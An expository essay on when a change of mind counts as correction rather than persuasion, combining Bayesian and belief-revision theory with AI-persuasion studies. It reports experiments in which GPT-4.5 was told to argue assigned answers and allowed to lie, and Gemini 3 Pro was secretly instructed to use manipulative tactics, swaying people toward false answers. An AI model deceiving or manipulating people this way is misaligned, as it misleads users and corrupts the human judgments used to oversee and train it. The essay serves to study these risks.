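# Correction or persuasion: what it shows when an explanation changes someone's judgment

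## The problem: two judgments and an argument in between

People often change a judgment after hearing why they should. A patient may agree to a different treatment after hearing a doctor's reasons, or a referee may raise a paper's score after reading the author's reply. The explanation may have exposed a mistake in the earlier judgment, or it may only have been convincing, and people can construct convincing explanations for false conclusions as well as true ones. Psychologists study such changes as persuasion and advice-taking, and logicians study them as belief revision. The topic now has practical importance in AI research because AI systems can argue fluently for almost any position, and their developers rely on human judgments to check and train them. Here, persuasion means any change of judgment caused by someone's communication, for better or worse. Correction is the narrower case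 in which the change removes an error and happens because someone showed the error.

One question in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) involves four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible faces are 3, 8, blue and red. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with an even number is blue on the back. The options are "the 8 and the blue" and "the 8 and the red". Suppose a participant picks the 8 and the blue. An AI adviser explains to her that the blue card cannot break the rule, because the rule allows an odd number behind blue, whereas the red card breaks it if there is an even number on the other side. She thinks this over and switches to the 8 and the red, which is the right answer.

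Suppose another participant starts with the 8 and the red. The adviser tells him that the rule connects even numbers with blue, so a proper test means turning the 8 to see whether it is blue and the blue to see whether it is even. The adviser adds that red does not appear in the rule. The participant thinks this over and switches to the 8 and the blue, which is wrong. Like hers, the record of his session contains an answer, an explanation that addresses it, and a different answer.

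The two explanations are illustrations, but Jones and colleagues created this situation in their experiments. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. For each of these questions, the researchers assigned the model an answer, told it to argue for that answer as effectively as it could, and allowed it to lie. Participants knew that the model might sometimes be wrong. On the last of the five questions, the model always argued against the participant's first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

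Participants adopted the model's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers had deliberately picked a last question on which the participant felt unsure. But where people started out confident, Jones and colleagues found that the model had more success with true answers than with false ones.

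A careful reader can sometimes tell the two records apart from the explanations alone. Jones and colleagues used another language model to tag the conversations from all four of their experiments. It found false statements by the AI adviser in 94% of the conversations where the adviser defended a false answer, against 7% where it defended a true one. But a reader has to know that a statement is false to tag it, and someone who knew that much about the cards would not have needed the adviser. Features that a reader could spot without knowing the answer differed less sharply. The adviser used calculations more often when defending true answers, and it more often began by saying that the participant's view was understandable when defending false ones.

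### Four histories

A person's first answer is right or wrong, and the person then keeps it or changes it. On a question with two options, this makes four possible sequences of answers. The table names each one and gives a rough count per hundred participants for the last question of the experiment just described, calculated from the percentages above.

| | Keeps the first answer | Changes it |
|---|---|---|
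| First answer right | right and kept (about 9) | harmful switch (about 42) |
| First answer wrong | wrong and kept (about 12) | helpful switch (about 37) |

Somebody who learned only that a participant had switched could say almost nothing about whether she had improved. Nor does a refusal to switch prove good judgment, since some participants sat through a correct explanation and held on to a wrong answer. (Where a question has more than two options there is a further possibility, a move from one wrong answer to another.)

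The proportions can be much better than this. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. According to their statistical model, people moved from a wrong answer to the right one on 25% of tasks with the weaker assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, and on 29% with the stronger one, GPT-4o. They moved from right to wrong on 12.3% and 8.6% respectively. So about one such switch in three was harmful with Llama, and fewer than one in four with GPT-4o. A switch was decent evidence of improvement in that setting but close to worthless as evidence in the experiment with the assigned answers, although a single switch would look much the same in both.

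When a more persuasive adviser changes someone's judgment, the change is not necessarily more likely to be a correction. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI and human persuaders on quiz questions. The AI raised people's accuracy more than the humans did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for incorrect ones.

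The four histories classify people by their first and last judgments, not by their reasons for changing them. In one of the conversations Jones and colleagues reproduce, a human adviser uses mistaken reasoning to talk a participant into the correct answer. This counts as a helpful switch, even though nobody showed the participant what was wrong with the earlier answer.

### Credence and conditionalization

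A participant who answers "the 8 and the blue" may be nearly certain or barely leaning that way. To capture this difference, philosophers often work with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues' confidence scale runs from undecided at 0% to certain at 100%. On a two-option question, a confidence of 21% therefore corresponds to a credence of about 0.6 in one's answer, and 76% to about 0.88.

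The standard norm for changing credences is conditionalization. According to *Conditionalization*, an entry in *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, when a person learns that something has happened, she should give a claim the credence she previously gave it on the supposition that this would happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. She first lists the possibilities and gives them credences that sum to 1. When evidence arrives, she sets the credence of every possibility incompatible with it to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

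Take the participant who starts with a credence of 0.6 in "the 8 and the blue" and 0.4 in "the 8 and the red". Suppose she thinks the adviser argues for the right answer 80% of the time, whichever it is. Her credence that blue is right and the adviser argues for red is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the other entries are calculated the same way. She then learns that the adviser argues for red.

| Possibility | Before | After zeroing | After rescaling |
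|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is right, adviser argues for blue | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue is right, adviser argues for red | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Red is right, adviser argues for red | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Red is right, adviser argues for blue | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence in "the 8 and the red" rises from 0.40 to 0.73, and she switches. The participant who began with the right answer does the same calculation with the colours exchanged. He starts at 0.6 for red, hears the adviser argue for blue, and ends at 0.73 for the wrong answer. Both have followed the norm exactly. The arithmetic doesn't depend on which answer is right, and the 80% is the participant's own estimate of the adviser's reliability, which may be badly wrong. If they had thought the adviser was right only half the time, the surviving credences would have been 0.30 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, so neither participant's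 credences would have changed.

A lot therefore depends on a person's starting credences, and Bayesians disagree about what to require of them. Subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that are coherent. Objective Bayesians also require them to be unbiased, which they take to mean, roughly, spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Neither view gives the participant the adviser's actual error rate.

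People also do not seem to learn how often an adviser is right unless they are told the correct answers. When Jones and colleagues gave participants the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been right on the first four questions persuaded them on the fifth 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong on all four. In a second experiment, without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Five short conversations are not much to go on, but without feedback, false advice in the first four made no measurable difference to how often the adviser persuaded people in the fifth.

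The example also simplifies by treating the adviser's choice of side as the only evidence and ignoring the reasoning. A real explanation gives the participant something to check, and if she can check it properly, she doesn't need to rely on her opinion of the adviser.

### What belief-revision theory settles

Logicians have studied the same step without numbers, asking how to fit a new claim into a body of beliefs that contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant approach, the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In this model a person's beliefs form a set K of sentences, including everything that follows logically from them. To revise K by a new sentence p, one first removes enough sentences that K no longer implies not-p, and then adds p and its consequences. In symbols,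 K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ÷ stands for removing a sentence and + for adding one. There are usually several ways to restore consistency, and the theory gives criteria for which are reasonable, such as giving up no more than necessary and giving up first the beliefs that matter least to the rest.

The model doesn't settle whether p should have been accepted. One of its basic postulates, known as Success, requires that p always belong to the revised set, so whoever applies the operation has already decided to believe the adviser. Many logicians find this too strong and have built alternatives. In one of them, credibility-limited revision, a person accepts p only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves her beliefs as they were. But a logician can only put formal conditions on that set. Whether the adviser's claim about the red card belongs in it depends on the cards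 and the adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the focus of the theory as "consistency rather than truthfulness". A participant can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one and adjust the rest of his beliefs to match without breaking any rule of revision.

The theory makes one distinction that the four histories lack. Logicians call a change of belief "revision" when it responds to new information about an unchanged world, and "updating" when the world has changed. Someone who says at noon that a shop is open, and at six that it is closed, may have been right both times. The card question has one fixed answer, so if someone switches, at least one of their answers is wrong. Many everyday questions don't have one fixed answer, and a changed judgment on them need not count against the old one.

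### Why the difference matters in practice

Other people act on the second judgment and may take it as evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not easily check alone. In its experiments, human judges questioned a language model about its answer and stated their confidence before and after. The study found no sign that the judges were more accurate than the model by itself. In 72 conversations, however, the judge ended up right although the model's guess was wrong. In 40 of these, the judge had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together by probing it from different directions. So an argument between the two judgments can help a judge find an error if the judge works to find it.

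Human judgments also become data, including data that developers use to train AI systems. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people who labelled news items and then saw a language model's label with its reasons. They changed 19.9% of their decisions after detailed explanations and 7.5% after brief ones, and some abandoned a label that had matched the reference. These figures are preliminary because there were only 51 changes. Presentation also had a strong effect in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Participants switched 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and they were 6.5 times as likely to switch with an explanation in words as with none. Of the other formats with the same content, only bar charts had a significant effect. A dataset that keeps only the final label doesn't record whether people changed their judgment or what kind of explanation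 they saw.

A judgment can also serve as permission, when a person reads an AI system's reasons and lets it go ahead. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode incorrect advice barely changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%, so the explanations had not helped people tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the better an explanation was at convincing users that the AI's answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers.

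Anyone with an answer key could look up which of the four histories had taken place, but Jones and colleagues point out that there seldom is one. People mostly consult an AI system about things they do not know. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, and a failed job application can have too many causes for anyone to blame the adviser. On many historical, political and personal questions, nobody ever learns the right answer.

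## What makes a change of mind a correction

Suppose a club's treasurer says on Monday that the club has £500 in its account, and on Wednesday she says £450. Someone who calls her first figure "wrong" could mean any of four things. It may have been false, because the account held £450 all along. It may have been unsupported by the evidence she had, because she was repeating last month's figure without checking a statement. It may have been a slip by her own standards, because she subtracted badly from the statement in front of her and would have seen the mistake if she had redone the sum. Or it may have been reasonable on Monday but out of date by Wednesday, because the club paid a £50 bill on Tuesday.

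### Four senses of "wrong"

A judgment can be wrong in one of these senses and not in the others. If last month's figure happened to be this month's as well, her answer was true but unsupported. Someone who makes two mistakes in a sum that cancel out has slipped but still gets a true result. And if the bank took a £50 charge on Sunday that no statement yet showed, her answer of £500 was already false on Monday through no fault of her own, since all her evidence supported it.

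The bill she paid on Tuesday doesn't make Monday's figure wrong, so when she changes the figure she is updating it, in the logicians' sense, rather than correcting it. The hidden bank charge is different, although people would probably describe both cases as new facts coming to light. Her Monday figure was already false when she gave it, so she corrects it when she learns of the charge. Whether a new fact leads to an update or a correction depends on whether it came about after the judgment or already existed but was unknown.

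Whether news of the hidden charge corrects her also depends on what she committed herself to. It can correct a flat answer about the £500. But suppose that on Monday she had said only that she was 90% sure of it. That confidence may have been right for the evidence she had. The news gives her a reason to lower it, but not to think that 90% was a mistake at the time.

When a judgment was unsupported, checking the person's answers against the facts may not reveal the correction. Suppose someone says an account holds £500, a colleague points out that she is quoting last month's figure, and she withdraws her answer until she has checked. She has corrected an error in her reasoning. But if the account turns out to hold exactly £500, someone comparing her answers with the bank's records will see that she gave up a right answer.

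Slips are usually the easiest errors to establish, because the person already accepts the standard she broke. But her standards may be bad. In their work on how people justify inferences, Stich and Nisbett explain that the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought principles of deductive inference were justified by their conformity with accepted practice. If "accepted" meant accepted by the person alone, a gambler who always thinks a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails would make no slip by betting on heads, but his judgment would still be unsupported. So sometimes an explanation only needs to show where a person broke her own rule, and sometimes it has to persuade her that the rule is bad, which is harder and gives her more to dispute.

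### The conditions for a correction, and three hard cases

A change of mind is a correction if the original judgment contained an error, the change removes that error, and the change happens because someone showed the person the error. False, unsupported and careless judgments all contain errors that a change might remove. A judgment that was true and reasonable when the person made it contains no such error, whatever happened afterwards.

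A person can reach a true belief through a bad argument. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to talk one participant into the right answer. The participant made a helpful switch, but it was not a correction, because he did not switch as a result of seeing his error.

Such cases may not be rare. In the experiment that compared human advisers with a language model, the humans made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the true answer, compared with 4.8% for the model. One question was about a helium balloon in a car that accelerates forwards. The balloon moves forwards too, because the air presses towards the back of the car and pushes the lighter balloon forwards. One human adviser argued for the true answer by falsely claiming that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A person who believed this could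 get the answer right and still have no way to work out that the balloon moves backwards when the car brakes. Jones and colleagues could not tell whether the advisers believed such claims or made them up to strengthen their case.

A false statement doesn't always keep a change of mind from being a correction. When the model made a false statement in support of a true answer, it was usually a wrong detail in an otherwise correct argument. Of the 23 conversations where the model did this, 11 were about whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother or rougher than the ball. The model repeatedly gave the wrong height for Mount Everest at that scale, for instance 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. One way to judge such a case is to substitute the true figure and check whether the argument still works. If it does, the participant was given a good reason to change his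 answer, despite the wrong number.

In the opposite case, a good argument leads to a false conclusion. This can happen because most arguments people hear offer evidence rather than proof, and good evidence is sometimes misleading. Suppose the treasurer correctly says the balance is £450, and a colleague then shows her a new bank statement that gives it as £500. Bank statements are nearly always right, and she would be foolish to ignore this one, so she changes her answer. But the statement contains a misprint, and her new answer is wrong.

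If she had worked out the £450 carefully, there was no error for her colleague to correct. If she had only guessed it, her error was that she had no grounds for it. The statement gave her grounds but also made her answer false. I don't think there is a single answer to whether she was corrected in that case. She was corrected on one point and misled on another, so anyone who calls such a change a correction needs to say which error they mean.

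Finally, people sometimes abandon a right answer because they cannot defend it. A man says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and a friend asks him how he knows. He can't remember where he learned it, and when the friend remarks that Sydney is much bigger and better known, he gives up his answer. The friend has not corrected him, because he had made no error. People know a great many things whose source they have forgotten, and his memory was decent evidence. It may still feel to him as if the friend has found a flaw in his reasoning.

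If he was only guessing, the friend's question did expose an error, because he had claimed to know something without grounds. He should then have become less confident. With two options and no reason for either, his credence in each should be about one half. To adopt the other answer, he needs a reason in its favour, and Sydney's size is a weak one, because plenty of capitals are not their country's largest city. Instead of becoming less confident, he exchanged one poorly supported answer for another, and the new one is false.

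### Persuasion by argument and by cue

None of this makes persuasion bad. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. The definition used here is based on the effect rather than the aim, but both are neutral about whether the methods were fair and whether the new judgment is better. A colleague who shows the treasurer her arithmetical mistake has therefore both persuaded and corrected her, even though people ordinarily say "only persuaded" as if the person had learned nothing.

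Whether a change of mind is a correction depends more on which part of the communication caused it. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain mixed findings in experiments on persuasion. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thinking about the issue. According to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, the model describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the message, and the quality of its arguments determines whether it persuades them. On the peripheral route, they rely more on the source, such as whether the speaker is an expert. A confident manner can also persuade people this way. People are more likely to take the central route when they are motivated to attend to the topic.

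In three of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI adviser was somewhat less successful with participants who said they enjoy thinking hard, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how much they said they enjoyed it. Participants' own ratings of their expertise in physics, logic and probability made no measurable difference. The effect is small, but it suggests that resisting a fluent argument takes effort as well as knowledge.

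Knowing whether someone changed their mind by the central or the peripheral route is not enough to tell whether the change was a correction. A participant who gives up the right cards after thinking hard about a bad argument has taken the central route to a false answer, and a person can reach a true answer by taking an expert's word without thinking about the reasons. The routes are also not cleanly separate. A First Look, a companion to a textbook on communication theory, notes that Petty and Cacioppo thought it impossible to list cues that are strictly peripheral. Other researchers have argued that people sometimes weigh a source's credibility on the central route. For example, a patient who asks how often her surgeon has done this operation is thinking carefully about a cue.

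She is also being sensible. A cue is evidence if it goes together with being right, and for somebody who can't assess the arguments it may be the best evidence there is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
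- whether further experts agree with one side
- what other people qualified to judge think of the two experts, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases on the question
- their past track records

A novice who can't tell whether two experts' claims are true may still notice that only one of them has an answer to every objection. This is some evidence that that expert knows more, though a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is. Some philosophers object to the whole approach of judging experts by indirect signs, because it takes expertise to apply the tests well. That seems right for many technical disputes, but less so for track records, at least where the novice can find out who was right in the past.

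Jones and colleagues found that feedback affects trust even when participants get no explanation. In one condition, participants saw only a hint that named an answer as correct. When the hints were always wrong and participants saw the correct answer after each question, the share who followed a hint that contradicted their own answer fell from 29% to 4% over four questions. When the hints were always right, the share stayed at around 30%.

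A confident tone is a much poorer guide to whether an adviser is right when the adviser can adopt it for any answer. A listener who still relies on it is using a rule that worked with other speakers.

Even a good cue doesn't show someone where her reasoning went wrong. An official answer key establishes that her answer was false, which is enough to correct the answer but not the reasoning behind it. A reliable adviser's word, without an explanation, only gives her reason to expect that she has made a mistake somewhere. She may be right to change her answer, and will probably be better off, but she hasn't yet seen an error and couldn't explain one to anyone else.

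### Three accounts of manipulation

People who feel they were talked into something often say they were manipulated. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

On the first view, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. Few everyday tactics bypass reasoning so completely, so some philosophers instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational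 influence would include too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes don't justify, and few people would call this manipulative.

Gorin (2014) gives a more surprising counterexample in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*. He imagines planning to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told you was true or well argued, and you had good reason to trust him. Yet if you read about the plan in his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. If Gorin is right, one person can manipulate another with arguments that also correct her mistakes.

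According to the trickery view, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. The usual example is *Othello*, in which Iago fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. In the philosopher Claudia Mills's version, a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account of manipulation, but rejects it.

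Peer pressure is the obvious difficulty. Suppose a boy's friends tell him, truthfully, that they will think less of him if he doesn't smoke. They have not deceived him, and he may be right about what will happen if he refuses. Gorin adds an objection to Mills in particular, who observes that manipulators care about whether a reason works and not about whether it is good. If so, he argues, they will use good reasons when those work best. He describes a candidate who cares only about global warming and argues persuasively for whatever other policies the voters like, so that she can win and act on global warming. He thinks that she has manipulated the people who vote for her, even if the policies she argues for are the right ones.

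On the third view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion, and peer pressure is the model case. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early study of informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees to take it to stay on good terms with him. Gorin gives a counterexample that involves trickery without pressure. A doctor thinks it futile to treat a ninety-year-old patient who is adamant that she wants the treatment. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, which is equally true, and she decides that it is too risky. He does not pressure her, but he chooses that wording because he knows it will put her off the treatment.

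Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves it unclear what the two have in common. Robert Noggle has recently answered that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets a person to act against her own better judgment. Others, including Shlomo Cohen, think that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept, and that cases only resemble the clear examples more or less closely.

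A judgment is an answer or decision that a person gives, and pressure, unlike trickery, can change it without changing what she believes. The patient in the informed-consent example changes his decision but, as far as anyone can tell, not his opinion of the drug. If a reviewer raises a score because an author keeps complaining, the new score is not evidence that the reviewer now thinks better of the paper.

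### How a change came about and whether it was an improvement

Manipulation can leave people better off. Gorin gives the example of a severely depressed patient whose illness keeps her from making a decision that her own considered judgments support. Her doctor describes the options in whichever way will get her to make it. Gorin regards this as manipulation but does not think it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. Many people would say the friend did something regrettable in a good cause, which they could hardly say if a bad method always produced a bad result.

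Honest methods can also do harm, as in the case of the colleague with the misprinted statement. So we have to ask separately how a change came about and whether it was an improvement. Massimo Renzo, whose account of manipulation stresses interference with a person's ability to respond to reasons, explicitly allows that a manipulator may lead someone to do what she has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The man who is right about the balloon because he thinks that helium defies gravity is in much the same position, whether or not his adviser meant to mislead him. When we call a change a correction, we imply both that an error is gone and that it went because someone showed it.

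Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a similar separation into their experiments. In their terms, manipulation does process harm when it undermines a person's reasoning, even if it fails, and outcome harm when it changes her beliefs or behaviour to her detriment. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side, while others read information cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. They counted the manipulative cues in its messages, and separately measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved.

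How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful it was at persuading participants. Making a model less manipulative would therefore not necessarily make it less persuasive, and a very persuasive model might use few of these cues. The researchers call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because either a manipulative message or a good argument in the same conversation could have changed a participant's view.

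## When a change of mind is evidence of an earlier error

Suppose 100 people answer a question with two options, and 60 of them get it right. They then discuss it with an adviser. Afterward, 20 of the 40 who were wrong switch to the right answer, and 6 of the 60 who were right switch to the wrong one. If we know only that a participant switched, the probability that her first answer was wrong is 20 in 26, or about 77%.

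Now suppose the question is easier, so that 90 of the 100 people start out right, and they respond to the adviser at the same rates as before. Half of the 10 who were wrong switch, and so do one in ten of the 90 who were right, which makes 5 and 9 people. Of the 14 who changed their minds, only 5, or about 36%, had been wrong the first time.

### The switching formula

Let *a* be the share of people whose first answer is right, s_w the share of wrong answers that people switch, and s_r the share of right answers that they switch. Helpful switches then make up (1 − a)s_w of the whole group and harmful ones a·s_r, so

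P(was wrong | switched) = (1 − a)s_w / [(1 − a)s_w + a·s_r]

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is Bayes' theorem applied to switching, and it is easier to see what matters if we write it as odds:

odds that a switcher was wrong = (1 − a)/a × s_w/s_r

The first factor is the odds that she was wrong before anyone spoke to her. The second is how many times more likely people are to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which is 5 in both examples. On the harder question, the odds that she was wrong rise from 2:3 to 10:3. On the easier one, they rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a big change but still leaves an error less likely than not.

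Most switches are helpful only if s_w/s_r is greater than a/(1 − a), and the group's accuracy rises under the same condition. It rises from 60% to 74% in the first example and falls from 90% to 86% in the second. When s_w/s_r is 5, accuracy rises only if it starts below about 83%, so a discussion that improves a group's answers to hard questions can make its answers to easy ones worse.

If s_w and s_r are equal, they cancel, and the formula gives 1 − a, the original chance of error. Suppose the adviser's charm makes half of all participants switch, whatever they first thought. On the harder question, 20 people who were wrong and 30 who were right change their answers. Of these 50 switchers, 40% were wrong, just as in the whole group. The result would be the same if the adviser persuaded everybody. When an argument moves everyone equally, a switch is therefore no evidence about who was wrong.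 The experiment by Jones and colleagues with the assigned answers came close to this, since people gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. If people give up right answers more readily than wrong ones, a switch is evidence that the first answer was right.

A refusal to switch is also evidence about the first answer. On the harder question, 74 people keep their first answer, and 54 of them are right. So a participant who doesn't switch is 73% likely to be right, compared with 60% before the discussion.

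The ratio s_w/s_r depends on both the adviser and the participants. Suppose the adviser argues for the true answer 80% of the time, whatever the participant first said. Suppose also that participants who hear an argument against their answer accept it 62.5% of the time if it supports the true answer and 50% of the time if it supports the false one. Then s_w is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and s_r is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the rates in the examples. The adviser's reliability multiplies the ratio by 4, while the participants' ability to tell good arguments from bad multiplies it by only 1.25. If the adviser instead argued against whatever each participant said, the ratio would fall to 1.25, and only about 45% of the switchers on the harder question would have been wrong before they switched.

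So a high ratio doesn't show that people can evaluate arguments. They may simply have had a good adviser, and they would do much worse with a bad one.

Anyone who applies the formula to a particular person also has to decide which group's rates to use. If she was 90% confident and people with her confidence are right 90% of the time, *a* should be 0.9, even if only 60% of all participants were right. The switching rates should also come from people like her, since confident people may be less likely to switch. "Wrong" here means that her earlier judgment was false, not that it was unsupported or careless.

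### Trusting the judgment one expects to reach

A person can ask a similar question about herself before she hears the argument. If she knew she would be nearly certain of the other answer by tomorrow, should she adopt it today?

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, Reflection, on which she should:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

Here Cr0 stands for her credences now, Cr1 for her credences at some later time, and A for any claim. Supposing that she will later believe A to degree r, she should believe it to degree r now. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.4 or at 0.8, she should now be at 0.6. She can expect to change her mind without expecting her credence to rise or fall on average.

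A later paper, *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995), gives the idea some support with an everyday example. A weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and revises the figure overnight. A colleague studies his methods and discovers that, whatever data come in, the morning figure will be below 20%. The forecaster clearly has a problem, and a viewer who knew about it would not take the 50% seriously. Van Fraassen draws a weaker principle from the case, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may later hold.

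Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection by arguing that anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. He illustrates this with a boy who thinks one toy block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. The boy trades three marbles for one block now, buys them back for nine blocks a year later, and has lost eight blocks. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the principle on such arguments, because they depend on a model of decision-making that may be too simple.

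Other philosophers have found many cases where following Reflection seems to be a mistake. Briggs (2009) sorts them into six types in *Distorted Reflection*. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, then under Reflection you should be 99% sure now. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that he can make you completely sure he knows. If he then reports heads, you will be certain of heads. Under Reflection, you should already be certain of heads on the supposition that you will be certain of it later.

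Briggs adds the case of William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. You are agnostic about God, but you expect to become 90% sure that God exists if you enrol for a doctorate there. Your enrolment is surely not evidence for God's existence.

In these cases, as with the charming adviser, you would become convinced whether or not the belief was true. The drug will convince you that you can fly even if you can't, so your future conviction is no evidence that you can.

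### How far to trust it

Briggs keeps Reflection but limits when it applies. Under *Qualified Reflection*, a person should obey the principle if she is certain that she will respond to her evidence by conditionalization (the standard rule for changing credences) and that whatever she takes herself to have learned will be true. This follows from the probability axioms given some idealizing assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences perfectly.

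If you take LSQ, you will either believe more than your evidence supports or accept false evidence, so you will fail one of the two conditions. In the case of William James University, you should defer to your future self if the professors will make you sensitive to a kind of evidence you have been missing, but not if they will only lower your standards. A change in someone's standards can therefore be an improvement or a corruption, and she can't tell which just from knowing that it will happen.

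The clause also implies that someone who foresees being corrected already has a reason to doubt her judgment, which some people will dislike. A scientist at a small-town university has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens, who devised a version of this case, thought she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her confidence now if she expects that evidence to be genuine and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly.

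Hardly anybody can be certain that she will respond perfectly to good evidence, so Briggs also offers a principle for everyone else, *Distorted Reflection*:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is the amount by which she expects r to overshoot what her evidence will support. To find it, she lists the ways in which she might come to have credence r in A, works out how far r would exceed the credence she now thinks justified in each, and takes the average, weighted by how likely each way is. In symbols, with W standing for each of these ways,

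D_r = Σ [r − Cr0(A | W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

If she expects to be underconfident, D_r is negative.

Take Persi again. Suppose he reports heads. By your present lights, there is a 90% chance that he knows the result and is reporting it correctly, a 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right, and a 5% chance that he is guessing and is wrong. So his report justifies a credence of 0.95 in heads, but he will talk you into a credence of 1. There is a 50% chance that he will report heads, and this is the only way in which you could become certain of it. Therefore

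D_1 = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05

and on the supposition that he will make you certain of heads, you should now be 95% sure.

Briggs then changes the story so that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, which you could notice but won't. He will report heads slowly with probability 0.45, in which case your certainty will be fully justified, and quickly with probability 0.05, in which case your confidence should be only 0.5. The expected overshoot is again [(1 − 1) × 0.45 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.05] / 0.5 = 0.05. After a report of heads, you will always be slightly too confident in the first story, whereas in the second you will usually be right to be certain but will be much too confident one time in ten. Before you speak to him, this difference doesn't affect how much you should trust the conviction you expect to have.

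The switching formula gives the same kind of discount. Suppose the participants in the two opening examples know their chances of being right and their switching rates, and everyone who switches becomes certain of the new answer. A participant deciding beforehand how much to trust that certainty should be 77% sure of the new answer on the harder question and only 36% sure on the easier one. The overshoot is therefore 0.23 on the harder question and 0.64 on the easier one.

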